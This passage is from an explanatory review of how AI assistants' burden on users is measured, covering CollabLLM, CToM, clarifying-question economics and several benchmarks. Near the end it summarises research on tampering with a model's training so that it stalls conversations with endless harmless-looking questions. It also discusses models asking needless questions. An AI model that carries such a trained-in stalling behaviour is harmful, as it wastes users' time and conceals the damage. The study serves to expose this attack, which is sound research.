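Differences in waiting time add more uncertainty. According to a notice in the study's interface, dated 20 January, the assistants' responses were now ten times faster. If the results include sessions from before that date, some participants waited much longer than others for the same amount of text. Token counts are an unreliable guide to elapsed time even when no user is involved. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which measures AI agents on reasoning problems, reports a case in which an agent generated 24.6% fewer tokens than the direct baseline but took 49.6% longer.

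### The eight-exchange minimum

Wu and colleagues required at least eight exchanges, which gave them enough conversation to study but meant they couldn't learn whether CollabLLM reduces the number of exchanges people need. Someone who was happy with the document after three exchanges still had to think of five more things to say. Many participants may have been in this position, since the simulated document conversations that Wu and colleagues generated for training averaged only 4.6 exchanges.

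The minimum could easily conceal a larger effect than the one the study found. If CollabLLM's users all stopped at eight exchanges, then each exchange took about 2.3 minutes, and they saved 129 seconds over Base, or about 16 seconds per exchange. An assistant that let people finish after five exchanges at the same pace would save them about seven minutes, but it would show no saving under the study's rules. The minimum could also hide an assistant's slowness, since one that needs eight exchanges to produce an acceptable document would look as quick as one that needs three if each exchange took the same time.

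The minimum number of exchanges may also have affected the ratings. Satisfaction with Base fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while satisfaction with CollabLLM and Proactive Base rose. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that CollabLLM keeps people engaged for longer. But if Base's users already had a finished document by then, their satisfaction may have fallen because they had to continue. An assistant that asks questions gives people something to do in the remaining exchanges.

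The instructions also favoured assistants that ask questions, because participants were told to share their notes gradually instead of pasting them all in at once. Outside the study, someone with a page of notes could paste it into the first message with almost no typing, which might make most of the questions unnecessary. The measured times therefore apply best to people who start with a rough idea and work it out during the conversation. Even these people may need to edit the text afterwards, and neither the token counts nor the recorded times would include that work. One user quoted on Wu and colleagues' project page felt that CollabLLM's opening questions had reduced the editing needed to make the text personal, while others in the study said that its output took additional effort to personalise.

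## Collaborative Theory of Mind: counting the user's replies separately

CollabLLM's results left out what users had to write. In work from October 2026, Zeng and colleagues count users' writing separately for an assistant trained to need fewer corrections, using a method called Collaborative Theory of Mind (CToM). In psychology, theory of mind means working out what another person knows, wants or intends. CToM applies this narrowly, by having the assistant guess how the user would reply to a draft before deciding whether to show it.

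### Revising before the user sees a draft

In each round, the assistant asks a question, writes a draft, or commits, which submits the last draft the user saw. After writing a draft, it writes the reply it expects from the user. Fixed rules check the wording of that predicted reply and count a question mark or a word such as "wrong" or "still" as dissatisfaction. The assistant revises the draft until it predicts a satisfied user or has made three revisions, and only then shows the result.

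The assistant is Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the larger Qwen3-32B simulates the user. Training moves the assistant's predictions closer to the simulated user's actual replies. To get replies to the hidden drafts as well, Zeng and colleagues ask the simulated user after each conversation how it would have responded to them. A second training signal comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the assistant holds four conversations about the same task and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

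The user has to wait while the assistant writes its hidden drafts. In maths, a draft with its three revisions and four predictions can use up to 9,728 tokens. At 100 tokens a second, a round that used all of them would take more than a minute and a half. The cost formula has no term for this wait.

### Three costs and a very small weight

For each conversation, the cost is

cost = 0.5 × (n ÷ N) + 0.1 × min(1, user tokens ÷ Bᵤ) + 0.4 × min(1, visible assistant tokens ÷ Bₐ).

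Here n is the number of user messages, including the opening request, and N is the maximum, which is 4 in maths and 6 in coding and writing. Both token counts are totals for the whole conversation. Bᵤ is 332 tokens in maths and 2,000 in the other two tasks, while Bₐ is 1,024 in maths, 600 in coding and 900 in writing. Each term is a fraction of its limit, so the cost always lies between 0 and 1. The reward is then

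reward = task score − 0.01 × cost,

with the task score also running from 0 to 1.

Suppose a user sends an 80-token maths problem and gets a wrong 400-token solution. After the user objects in 40 tokens, the assistant gives a correct solution of the same length. The cost is 0.5 × 2/4 + 0.1 × 120/332 + 0.4 × 800/1,024, or 0.599, and the reward is 0.994. If the first solution had been right, the cost would have been 0.305 and the reward 0.997. Sparing the user that correction adds only 0.003 to the reward, so an assistant would have to spare about 340 users the same correction to make up for one wrong answer. A thousand visible assistant tokens carry a penalty of 0.004 here, compared with 0.5 for a thousand tokens in CollabLLM's maths reward.

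The formula counts the user's writing separately but penalizes it very little. In coding, the penalty for a token the user writes is a thirteenth of the penalty for one the user reads, although typing a word takes at least four times as long as reading one. Each message also adds a penalty equal to that for 125 assistant tokens, which makes up for some of this, but the length of the message hardly matters. The penalty is 0.085 for a 27-token reply, about the average in the coding experiment, and 0.097 for a reply ten times as long.

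The limit on assistant tokens also weakens the penalty in writing tasks. All versions of CToM showed an average of more than 900 tokens per writing conversation, and text beyond the limit does not increase the penalty.

### Results in maths, coding and writing

Zeng and colleagues tested the assistant on 365 competition maths problems, and on 114 coding tasks and 117 writing tasks from CollabLLM's data. The maths score is the percentage of conversations in which the assistant shows a correct answer, and the coding score is the percentage of automatic tests passed. The writing score is ROUGE-L, which compares a document with the original article by the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order.

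The first baseline, Prompting Base, is the untrained Qwen3-8B with a short prompt. The second, Naive GRPO, is the same model with the same prompt, trained on the reward above but without the drafting and prediction steps. Three other versions keep those steps but leave out the effort penalty, the prediction training, or both. In the table, turns are the assistant's, and user replies exclude the opening request.

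| Task | Assistant | Task score | Turns | Visible assistant tokens | User replies | User tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Prompting Base | 69.1 | 1.23 | 1,104 | – | – |
| | Naive GRPO | 74.1 | 2.16 | 2,255 | – | – |
| | CToM | 79.6 | 1.78 | 541 | 2.24 | 89.9 |
| | No effort penalty | 82.2 | 1.71 | 871 | 2.23 | 92.8 |
| | No prediction training | 77.8 | 1.66 | 290 | 2.28 | 85.7 |
| | Neither | 77.2 | 1.73 | 581 | 2.42 | 105.8 |
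| Coding | Prompting Base | 34.0 | 1.65 | 235 | – | – |
| | Naive GRPO | 48.9 | 2.01 | 253 | – | – |
| | CToM | 51.1 | 3.57 | 460 | 2.57 | 68.6 |
| | No effort penalty | 54.4 | 3.98 | 527 | 2.98 | 77.5 |
| | No prediction training | 47.0 | 3.78 | 571 | 2.78 | 73.4 |
| | Neither | 48.1 | 4.29 | 550 | 3.29 | 82.4 |
| Writing | Prompting Base | 13.7 | 1.00 | 259 | – | – |
| | Naive GRPO | 17.9 | 1.00 | 353 | – | – |
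| | CToM | 19.1 | 4.89 | 960 | 3.89 | 86.9 |
| | No effort penalty | 19.2 | 6.00 | 1,396 | 5.00 | 113.3 |
| | No prediction training | 18.0 | 5.69 | 1,198 | 4.69 | 105.8 |
| | Neither | 18.1 | 5.79 | 1,168 | 4.79 | 104.5 |

CToM scores higher than both baselines on every task. Its lead over Naive GRPO is 5.5 points in maths, 2.1 in coding and 1.2 in writing. The coding lead is about half its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

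Prediction training raises the score with or without the effort penalty. With the penalty, it also reduces the number of user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. The 17% reduction is far too large to be sampling noise.

### Why the baselines look so economical

The baselines would be the least demanding assistants in coding and writing if effort were judged by turns alone. In writing, both average exactly one turn. They write the document straight away, although their prompt requires them to ask clarifying questions. In coding, Naive GRPO almost always sends two messages, presumably a question and then the program.

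Neither baseline revises a program or document in response to feedback. In coding conversations where the first program failed at least one test, Zeng and colleagues found that the baselines' scores stayed at 20.9 and 30.0, because their conversations ended with that program. CToM reached 38.4 one turn later and finished at 46.2. A user who received the failing program would still have to repair it, but turn and token counts would not include that work.

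The same thing seems to have happened to some of Prompting Base's maths conversations. It failed 31% of the time, but its conversations averaged 1.23 turns, so at most 23% of them went beyond the first answer. At least a quarter of its failures must therefore have ended without a correction from the user.

The prompts contributed to this pattern. The baselines submit a program or document by beginning a message with a set phrase, which ends the task. Unlike CToM's instructions, theirs don't describe showing a draft first. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the baselines would have used feedback if told to collect it.

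Longer conversations did not always produce better results. In coding, the version of CToM with neither training signal scored 48.1 with 3.29 user replies, while the Naive GRPO baseline scored 48.9 with about one. The baselines' low reply counts are still a misleading measure of user effort.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, avoid rewarding this kind of silence by classifying a session as high effort if the agent gives a wrong solution to a vague request without asking anything. This adds an estimate of the user's work in finding and correcting the mistake, which a count of messages leaves out.

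### Averaging only the conversations that continue

Zeng and colleagues leave the baselines out of their comparison of user effort. For the four versions of CToM, they average user replies and user tokens only over conversations with at least one reply, reasoning that the others required no input from the user. This keeps conversations that ended immediately from lowering the average, but it also excludes the assistant's best results, because a conversation with no replies may be one where the first answer was right.

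The average number of user replies per continuing conversation can be higher for a better assistant. For example, two assistants might each receive 100 problems. The first solves 50 immediately, 30 after one reply and 20 after three replies. Its users write 90 replies in total, or 1.8 per continuing conversation. The second solves the 30 intermediate problems immediately too, so its users write only 60 replies. But its average is 3.0, because only the 20 hardest problems still need replies.

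This problem does not arise in coding and writing, because the assistant cannot commit until it has shown a draft and the user replies to every draft, so every conversation has at least one reply. A maths conversation, however, ends as soon as the assistant shows a correct answer. The number of replies is one less than the number of assistant turns, so the average over all maths conversations can be calculated.

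| Maths | Replies per continuing conversation | Replies per conversation, all included |
|---|---|---|
| CToM | 2.24 | 0.78 |
| No effort penalty | 2.23 | 0.71 |
| No prediction training | 2.28 | 0.66 |
| Neither | 2.42 | 0.73 |

Among conversations that continued past the first answer, CToM needs fewer replies than the version with neither training signal. Across all conversations it needs slightly more, and its average is the highest of the four versions. About 35% of CToM's maths conversations continued past the first answer, compared with 29% of those without prediction training. The differences in the last column are small relative to their standard errors, so CToM may not actually need more replies from maths users, but the data don't support the claim that it needs fewer.

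Sun and colleagues' results have a similar weakness. The researchers measure how well an agent follows the user's preferences about interaction, but average that score only over sessions in which the agent asked a question, so an agent that rarely asks is judged on a small and possibly unusual set of sessions. Reporting the share of sessions left out and the average over all sessions would show readers how much the selection matters.

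### The price of brevity

The clearest trade-off between effort and accuracy is in maths. Adding the effort penalty lowers CToM's score from 82.2 to 79.6 and cuts the text it shows users from 871 tokens to 541, which saves about 250 words, or roughly a minute of reading. Over 100 problems, users would save about 104 minutes and lose 2.6 correct answers, or about 40 minutes saved for each correct answer lost. That might be a good trade for someone checking routine homework, but few engineers would accept it.

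The version without the penalty also scores higher than CToM under the reward that includes the penalty. The rewards are 0.816 and 0.792 in maths, and 0.537 and 0.504 in coding. In maths, the version without the penalty has a cost of 0.55, compared with 0.43 for CToM. These figures use the average number of turns and visible tokens, and leave out the small term for user tokens. The approximations do not change which version scores higher, because the penalty can never exceed 0.01 and the gaps in task score are 0.025 in maths and 0.034 in coding. For CToM to score higher, the weight on cost would have to be about 0.2 in maths and 0.4 in coding.

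On writing tasks, the rewards are practically equal at 0.183, and the penalty offers a much better trade-off between user effort and score. Without the penalty, every conversation runs to the six-turn limit. CToM saves the user about one reply and 436 tokens of reading, or around two minutes in total, and scores only 0.1 lower.

The losses in accuracy are less certain than the savings in text. The reduction of 330 tokens in maths is about six times its standard error. If the two versions' results are treated as independent, the 2.5-point gap in maths accuracy has a standard error of about 2.3, and the 3.4-point gap in coding has one of about 4.4. Both versions worked on the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would be more precise, but the published standard errors are not based on such a comparison. They also do not cover differences between training runs, and Zeng and colleagues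 list only one random seed.

In a second comparison, between the two versions without prediction training, the penalty halves the visible text in maths, from 581 tokens to 290, while the score rises slightly. If shortening answers always lowered accuracy, the score should have fallen in both comparisons. The safest reading is that the penalty made maths answers shorter and that its effect on accuracy is unknown.

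### How a weight of 0.01 can still shape training

The penalty is worth at most one percentage point of accuracy, but it could remove a third of the text, probably because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each conversation's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

If four conversations all end in a correct answer and have costs of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, their rewards run from 0.997 down to 0.994. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the lowest-cost conversation a training signal of +1.16 and the highest-cost one a signal of −1.16. If the weight on cost were 0.5 instead of 0.01, the differences and the standard deviation would both be 50 times larger, so the signals would be the same.

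Now suppose the conversation with the largest effort penalty ends in a wrong answer. Its reward falls to −0.006, the standard deviation rises to about 0.5, and the three correct conversations receive nearly identical signals of 0.502, 0.500 and 0.498. With such a small weight, effort therefore has almost no influence when the task scores differ and a strong influence when they are equal.

Ties should be common in maths, where an answer is either right or wrong and the assistant is usually right. Two writing conversations, by contrast, will rarely have exactly the same ROUGE-L score. This fits the results, since maths is the only task in which the penalty clearly reduced visible text in both comparisons.

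The same arithmetic applies when all four answers are wrong, so it rewards the quickest failure. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) proves a version of this for pairs of wrong answers, where the size of the length penalty cancels out and the signal grows without limit as the two lengths get closer. Its remedy is to penalise length only when the answer is correct. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division by the standard deviation improved results when rewards were noisy and close together, because the division magnified very small differences. Without the division, a developer would have to choose the weight on user effort more carefully, since the weight would no longer cancel out when the task scores are equal.

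### More questions and lower scores

After training, questions make up 0% of CToM's actions in maths, 2.9% in coding and 32.7% in writing. To test whether it had stopped asking too early, Zeng and colleagues added a bonus for varying its actions. The share of questions rose on all three tasks, but the scores fell.

| Task | Questions, % of actions | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.0 → 22.1 | 79.6 → 72.6 |
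| Coding | 2.9 → 20.6 | 51.1 → 48.9 |
| Writing | 32.7 → 46.1 | 19.1 → 18.8 |

Only the fall in maths is clearly larger than chance. It happens because the problem is fully stated, the simulated user is not allowed to help solve it, and each question uses one of the four turns in which the assistant could have shown an answer.

However, the bonus rewarded varied behaviour in general rather than questions in particular. In maths, it also raised the share of commit actions from 2.4% to 9.6%, and some of those will have ended conversations in which another draft could have succeeded. The experiment is therefore good evidence against asking more often for its own sake, but little evidence about well-chosen questions, whose value depends on what the answer changes.

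### One simulated user and no people

No published test has had real people use CToM, and Zeng and colleagues call a study with people the most important next step. The simulated user makes some of the work look easier than it would be for a person. In maths, it has the correct answer and objects whenever the assistant is wrong, so the assistant can make up to four attempts and have each one reliably checked. A person who needs help with a problem usually can't check the solution, and trying to may be the most tiring part of the conversation.

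CToM also trains and tests with the same simulated user. Zeng and colleagues measure how closely the words in the predicted and actual replies match using F1, where identical sets of words would score 100. In coding, the score rises from 14.0 before training to 43.8 after. Some of that improvement may come from learning the habits of the one model that plays the user, which is told to reply briefly and to say "ok" when the code looks right. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained against role-playing models did much worse when tested with a simulated user based on real people's messages.

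Real users also object differently from simulated ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out customer-service tasks that 31 simulated users had also attempted. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and tended to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake. An assistant that decides whether to revise by predicting complaints could easily be misled by a simulated user that complains less than people do.

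A change in user effort seen in simulation may go in the opposite direction with real people. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained the same Qwen3-8B model to ask questions before writing a prompt for an image generator. In simulations where the assistant decided when to stop, training made it ask more questions. But in a test with 76 people, users answered an average of 2.81 questions per image with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one. With the trained model, they also finished sooner (440 seconds instead of 534), even though the dialogue was longer (267 words instead of 195).

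Unlike the simulated users, the people decided for themselves when to stop answering. M R and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they felt they had told the assistant enough. The simulated users either answered everything or quit at a randomly chosen point, so better questions could not make them finish earlier.

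## Clarifying questions: when an answer is worth the user's trouble

A clarifying question requires immediate effort from the user, but it may prevent a wrong answer and the repairs that would follow. Asking is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than that effort.

### The price at which asking stops paying

In the earlier overtime formula example, suppose that only two rules are possible. Overtime starts either after 40 hours in a week or after 8 hours in a day. The assistant judges from the request that the weekly rule is 70% likely. The user would need four minutes to notice a wrong formula, explain the fault and check a replacement.

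If the assistant doesn't ask, its best guess is the weekly rule. It will be wrong 30% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 minutes, or 72 seconds. A question that settles the matter removes this loss, so it is worth asking if it costs the user less than 72 seconds. In general,

break-even price = chance that the best guess is wrong × loss from a wrong guess.

| Chance that the best guess is right | Break-even price if a mistake costs 4 minutes | Break-even price if a mistake costs 1 hour |
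|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 70% | 72 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 12 seconds | 3 minutes |

A user who knows the rule can answer in a few seconds, so asking is nearly always worthwhile. If the user needs three minutes to find their employment contract and a mistake takes four minutes to fix, they are better off letting the assistant guess. But if the formula is going straight into a payroll, where a mistake takes an hour to fix, they should look for the contract unless the assistant is at least 95% sure of its guess.

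Instead of asking, the assistant can make a wrong guess quicker to fix. If it writes the weekly formula and states which rule it assumed, the user might correct a mistake in one minute instead of four. A question would then be worth asking only if it took less than 18 seconds of the user's time, down from 72.

These figures assume that the user's answer is always right. If users name the wrong rule 10% of the time, asking lowers the chance of a wrong formula only from 30% to 10%, and the question is worth 48 seconds. If they are wrong 30% of the time, the question is worth nothing. Asking also gains nothing when the request already contains all the information needed, as in the maths problems on which Zeng and colleagues pushed their assistant to ask more.

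The calculation comes from the decision theory of the 1960s, where it is called the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. Their assistant estimates how likely each intention is, predicts how the user might answer a question, and re-estimates the probabilities for each possible answer. The value of a question q is then

VoI(q) = sum of (p(y) × V(y)) − V(now),

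where p(y) is the probability of answer y, V(y) is the expected value of the best action after hearing it, and V(now) is the expected value of acting immediately. The assistant asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a fixed price, and stops asking when no question is worth its price.

The method accounts for the stakes, which a rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 90%" ignores. In the experiments, a correct guess earned 1 point in an animal-guessing game and 10 points in a medical diagnosis task. At 90% confidence, a question that removes all doubt raises the expected score by 0.1 points in the game and 1 point in the diagnosis. If each question deducts 0.5 points, it is worth asking only in the diagnosis. Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question penalty.

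The method uses the model's own probabilities, so an overconfident model will undervalue questions. The method also evaluates one question at a time, which can hide the value of two questions that are only useful together. Suppose a bonus is due if exactly one of two independent conditions holds, and each has a 50% chance of holding. Learning about either condition alone leaves the odds of a bonus at 50:50, so each question seems worthless, even though the two answers together determine whether the bonus is due.

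### Prices in seconds

Researchers studying conversational search, in which people look for documents by talking to an assistant, had already modelled answering a question as one of several things a user could do instead. In the model of Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022), in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, the user can write a query, answer a question or assess a result, and each action has its own price. If the assistant shows results before asking, then

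cost = Q × [C_q + F × C_f + (1 + F) × A × C_a]

gain = Q^α × (1 + F)^γ × A^β.

Q is the number of queries, F the number of questions per query, and A the number of results the user assesses each time. C_q, C_f and C_a are the prices of a query, an answer and an assessment. The exponents describe how quickly the gain grows with each activity. If it grows fastest with queries and slowest with assessments, the solution implies that questions pay only when

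C_f < C_q × (γ − β) ÷ (α − β).

Answering a question is therefore worth at most a fraction of the effort of writing a new query, which is the obvious alternative. Azzopardi and colleagues did not estimate the exponents, so the model doesn't give this limit in seconds.

Their model of asking *before* showing results is less useful. Its formula for gain is Q^(α + γF) × A^β, and Q is 1 when there is a single query. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, under this model no question can improve the outcome of a single request, which is the situation an assistant most often faces.

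An earlier simulation study by some of the same researchers, *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search* (Aliannejadi, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2021), does cover that situation. The researchers timed 81 crowdworkers, who took an average of 29.3 seconds to write a query, 8.3 to answer a question, 6.3 to assess a search snippet and 17.0 to assess a web page. They used these times in more than 12 million simulated sessions. The table shows the most efficient way to find five relevant results under each strategy.

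| Strategy | Queries | Questions per query | Results assessed each time | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 3 | 0 | 9 | 338 |
| Questions before results | 1 | 5 | 11 | 209 |
| Questions after results | 2 | 1 | 10 | 409 |

Answering five questions before seeing any results took the user about 42 seconds but saved them two queries and 16 snippets, for a net saving of 129 seconds. Answering the questions would have saved time overall as long as each took less than about 34 seconds.

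Asking clarifying questions after showing results took longer than not asking, because the user had to go through a new list after each answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that theories of the value of information all predict this effect of timing, both for search and for agents on long tasks.

The figure of 8.3 seconds is probably too low for many real questions, because the crowdworkers had just read a description of the topic and had no needs of their own to work out. The margin up to 34 seconds leaves room for some extra thought, but not for a search through paperwork. The result also depends on how much effort the alternative takes. When Aliannejadi and colleagues lowered the effort assigned to queries, writing a new query was better than answering questions unless the user assessed fewer than two results per query.

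### Regret as a measure of questioning

A benchmark from July 2026 scores whole conversations in a similar way. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, start each task with an ambiguous request, such as who the main actors are in the film *Red Dust*, a title that several films share. The simulated user has one of these films in mind. The assistant can ask up to five questions in its own words, and software matches each one to a detail that separates the possible intentions, such as the year of release. The reward is

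reward = success − λ × assistant tokens − penalties,

where success is 1 if the assistant identifies the right intention and 0 otherwise, and λ is a fixed price per token. The assistant incurs a penalty if its question doesn't match any useful detail or comes after the intention is already clear. It also incurs one if the user's reply is uncertain, off topic or contradictory, or if the user refuses to answer. If it is still asking when it reaches the limit, the benchmark forces a final answer and applies another penalty.

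Regret is the difference between the reward of a reference planner and that of the assistant. The planner works directly with the list of possible intentions and the details that separate them, which the assistant has to work out from the request. Ta and colleagues then divide regret by the most that asking could have gained:

normalised regret = (planner − assistant) ÷ (planner − best immediate answer).

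If the reward is 0.95 for the planner, 0.45 for the best immediate answer and 0.70 for the assistant, regret is 0.25 and normalised regret is 0.5, meaning the assistant missed half of the available benefit. A normalised regret above 1 means the assistant would have done better to answer immediately. Plain regret ranks assistants in the same order as reward because each is measured against the same planner, so normalised regret is more informative.

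The table shows four of the models tested on factual questions with a cooperative simulated user.

| Model | Success | Questions asked | Token cost | Penalties | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.839 | 1.38 | 0.140 | 0.041 | 0.659 | 0.56 |
| GPT 4.1 | 0.793 | 1.20 | 0.113 | 0.021 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.795 | 2.14 | 0.219 | 0.137 | 0.439 | 0.97 |
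| K2-Think V2 | 0.745 | 4.08 | 4.584 | 0.476 | −4.236 | 8.75 |

GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were equally accurate, but Scout's users answered almost one more question per task. Under the benchmark's penalties, Scout scored barely better than it would have by guessing immediately. K2-Think V2 got about three quarters of the tasks right but still had a strongly negative reward.

K2-Think's success rate may also overstate how well it would do in actual use, since it includes answers that the benchmark forced after the fifth question. The model asked 4.08 questions on average, which is close to that limit. Without the limit, it might ask the user a sixth question instead of answering.

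Accuracy would also miss the extra effort required of less cooperative users. When simulated users sometimes contradicted themselves, Llama 4 Maverick's success rate fell only from 0.775 to 0.769, but the users had to answer 2.47 questions instead of 1.63.

The results for product search are worse than Ta and colleagues' discussion suggests. They describe Llama 4 Maverick as having the best balance of the three models tested, but its normalised regret was 0.99. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01. So none of the three did meaningfully better by asking questions than by picking a product immediately.

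Part of the regret is unavoidable, though. For most models, reward and regret add up to about 0.996, so the planner loses almost nothing to penalties. Even the most economical model lost 0.099 to the token penalty alone. The planner evidently incurs little or no penalty for wording its questions, so an assistant that was always right would still have a regret of about 0.1 with that token penalty.

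### Whose effort the token cost measures

The token cost covers only what the assistant writes, as do the token counts in CollabLLM's results, so two questions of equal length add the same amount to it however much work they take to answer. The penalty for uncertain replies partly makes up for this by discouraging questions that users can't answer, but it doesn't discourage questions that they can answer only with a lot of work.

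The benchmark's penalties can be compared with the answer times that Aliannejadi and colleagues measured. At 8.3 seconds per answer, Scout's users spent about 8 seconds more per task than GPT 4.1's. The gap in reward between the two is 0.22, a little over half of it from penalties. If the whole gap is meant to reflect the user's time, a correct answer is worth about 36 seconds of that time. That seems reasonable for the cast of a film, which anyone can look up, but much too low for a question about medication. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes uses may call for different trade-offs.

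Another reason K2-Think's score is a poor guide to user effort is that it may include text users never saw. K2-Think asked 3.4 times as many questions as GPT 4.1, but its token cost was 40 times as high. Hidden reasoning seems an unlikely explanation, because the three models tested with reasoning both on and off had slightly lower token costs with it on. K2-Think's reasoning may have ended up in its replies, where users would have had to read or skip it. If users never saw that text, most of the negative score reflects computing. The number of questions is easier to interpret and indicates a heavy burden on users either way.

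### Turns until the information suffices

To identify unnecessary questions, an evaluator has to know when the assistant had enough information to answer, which a count of questions doesn't show. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) uses tasks where software can determine that point exactly. In the logic tasks, a model receives rules and some facts about a fictional person called Alice, and has to decide whether another statement about her is true. It can ask for one missing fact per turn.

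The turn to sufficiency is the first turn at which the known facts and rules allow only one answer. Any questions after that are needless:

needless questions = total questions − questions asked up to sufficiency.

If an assistant asks five clarifying questions and the user's third answer gives it all the information it needs, the last two questions were needless. The over-questioning rate is the share of conversations with at least one needless question.

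| Missing facts | Model | Reached sufficiency | Correct | Average questions | Over-questioning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 2.1 | 58.5% |
| 1 | Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 21.3% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4.7 | 81.5% |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 67.5% | 2.8 | 27.0% |

With one fact missing, Gemini 3 Flash is nearly as accurate as GPT-5 and asks far fewer needless questions. With three missing, its low over-questioning rate is misleading, because conversations in which the model never gets enough information to answer cannot count as over-questioning. Among the conversations where the model did get enough, Gemini kept asking questions in two thirds (27.0 ÷ 40.5) and GPT-5 in 85%.

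Gemini's accuracy doesn't show how often it stopped too early. The statement about Alice is either true or false, so guesses made without enough information will be right half the time. If Gemini guessed in the 59.5% of conversations where it lacked enough information and answered correctly in the rest, its accuracy would be about 70%, close to the 67.5% observed.

Asking too much and stopping too early may both come from failing to identify which facts matter. When Huang and colleagues had models identify the smallest set of facts that would settle a problem, no model got more than 40% of the sets exactly right with two facts missing, or more than 20% with three. Models also tended to underestimate how many facts they needed. A model that can't identify the relevant facts can easily ask several questions about irrelevant ones. The measure doesn't count questions as needless if they come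 before the model has enough information, so it understates the number of unnecessary questions.

These rates are not a reliable guide to everyday conversations. The prompt warned models that the initial facts were insufficient and told them to ask before answering, which may have encouraged extra questions. The software that answered their questions was designed to reveal as little as possible while remaining truthful. On other tasks over-questioning was much rarer, at 2% to 8% for GPT-5 in problems about gene networks and no more than 3% for any model in maths. Huang and colleagues also treat every question as equally burdensome, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

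### Questions that take different amounts of work

Sun and colleagues drop that assumption when they train agents for programming and research tasks. They start with a precise request, make it vague, and give the precise version only to the simulated user. That user then grades each of the agent's questions by how much effort it takes to answer.

| Grade | What answering involves | Effect on reward |
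|---|---|---|
| Low | The answer is in the precise request | +0.05 per session if all questions are low-effort |
| Medium | The user thinks about it but has to say "I don't know" | −0.1 per question |
| High | The user has to do extra work, such as reading documentation or code | −0.5 per question |

One high-effort question therefore carries the same penalty as five medium-effort ones. Low-effort questions carry no penalty, so an agent could ask ten and still receive the bonus. Ta and colleagues' token cost, by contrast, rises with every question but ignores how hard each one is to answer. A better penalty would add a fixed amount for each interruption to a variable amount for the work of answering.

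For evaluation, Sun and colleagues grade each session by its most demanding question. An agent therefore can't offset one very demanding question with several easy ones, but a session with one high-effort question gets the same grade as a session with six.

The effort reward changed which questions the agent asked. On a task that involved finding the functions responsible for a software fault, 75.6% of its sessions stayed at low effort, compared with 37.8% for an agent trained without the reward. The agent trained with the reward also scored slightly higher on the task, at 56.3 against 53.4. Sun and colleagues suggest that without the reward, agents ask many poor questions instead of addressing what is holding them up.

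The benefit was less clear with people. In a study with 33 participants who had programming experience, the trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number about right in 79%. They rated it 3.75 overall, against 3.45 for the same model before training. But the trained agent also asked more questions of both kinds, high-effort and low-effort, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that more questions can increase perceived effort.

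They attribute this partly to the difference between simulated and real effort. The grade depends on where the answer can be found, and a language model can find a sentence in a long problem description almost instantly. The participants had the full description too but had to read it. A question can therefore count as low-effort in training and still take a person several minutes.

### Conversations that don't finish

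*Asking Forever* (Coalson, Fang and Hong, 2026) showed that someone can also deliberately tamper with a model's training to make it prolong conversations with one harmless-looking question after another. The paper tested four models with 3 to 22 billion parameters on general requests and school maths problems, using simulated users. Before the tampering, the models needed about one turn to give a complete answer. Afterwards, they averaged between 7 and 10 turns, and 10 was apparently the maximum. When the simulated user pressed for an answer, most conversations became slightly longer.

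Accuracy on the maths problems often changed little. With cooperative users, it fell from 86.4% to 81.5% for the smallest model and from 92.4% to 88.6% for the largest. Of the other two models, one stayed at about 82% and the other rose from 82.8% to 89.9%. Accuracy fell furthest, to 65.7%, when users pressed the smallest model.

These figures leave out most of the damage because Coalson and colleagues calculate accuracy only over conversations that a judge model classified as complete. The largest model averaged 9.8 turns with cooperative users. If the limit was 10, no more than a fifth of its conversations could have ended before the last turn, and an unknown share of the rest never produced an answer. Counting unfinished conversations as failures would include that loss in the accuracy figure. It would still not measure the effort of a user who got the right answer on the tenth turn, after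 replying to nine questions that the original model had not needed to ask.

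## Cost measured against a fixed budget or a recorded service dialogue

A raw count of user messages is hard to judge without an estimate of what the same task would have taken under some other arrangement. Nine replies to an assistant's questions would be a lot for a password reset and might be very few for a disputed bill, but they are clearly too many if the same model used to need none. Two evaluations from early 2026 provide such an estimate. MT-PingEval compares a conversation with a single long message, and CirrusBench compares an assistant's replies with those of a human support agent who handled the same case.

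### The same tokens in more or fewer turns

In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model players cooperate on five games. Each player has private information, such as a photograph or a chess position, that is too detailed to describe in full. Each may write up to 128 tokens per game, split evenly over its turns. In a two-turn game, one player sends a message of up to 128 tokens and the other answers immediately. In a 16-turn game, they alternate messages of at most 16 tokens, or about 11 words. Hidden reasoning does not count towards the budget.

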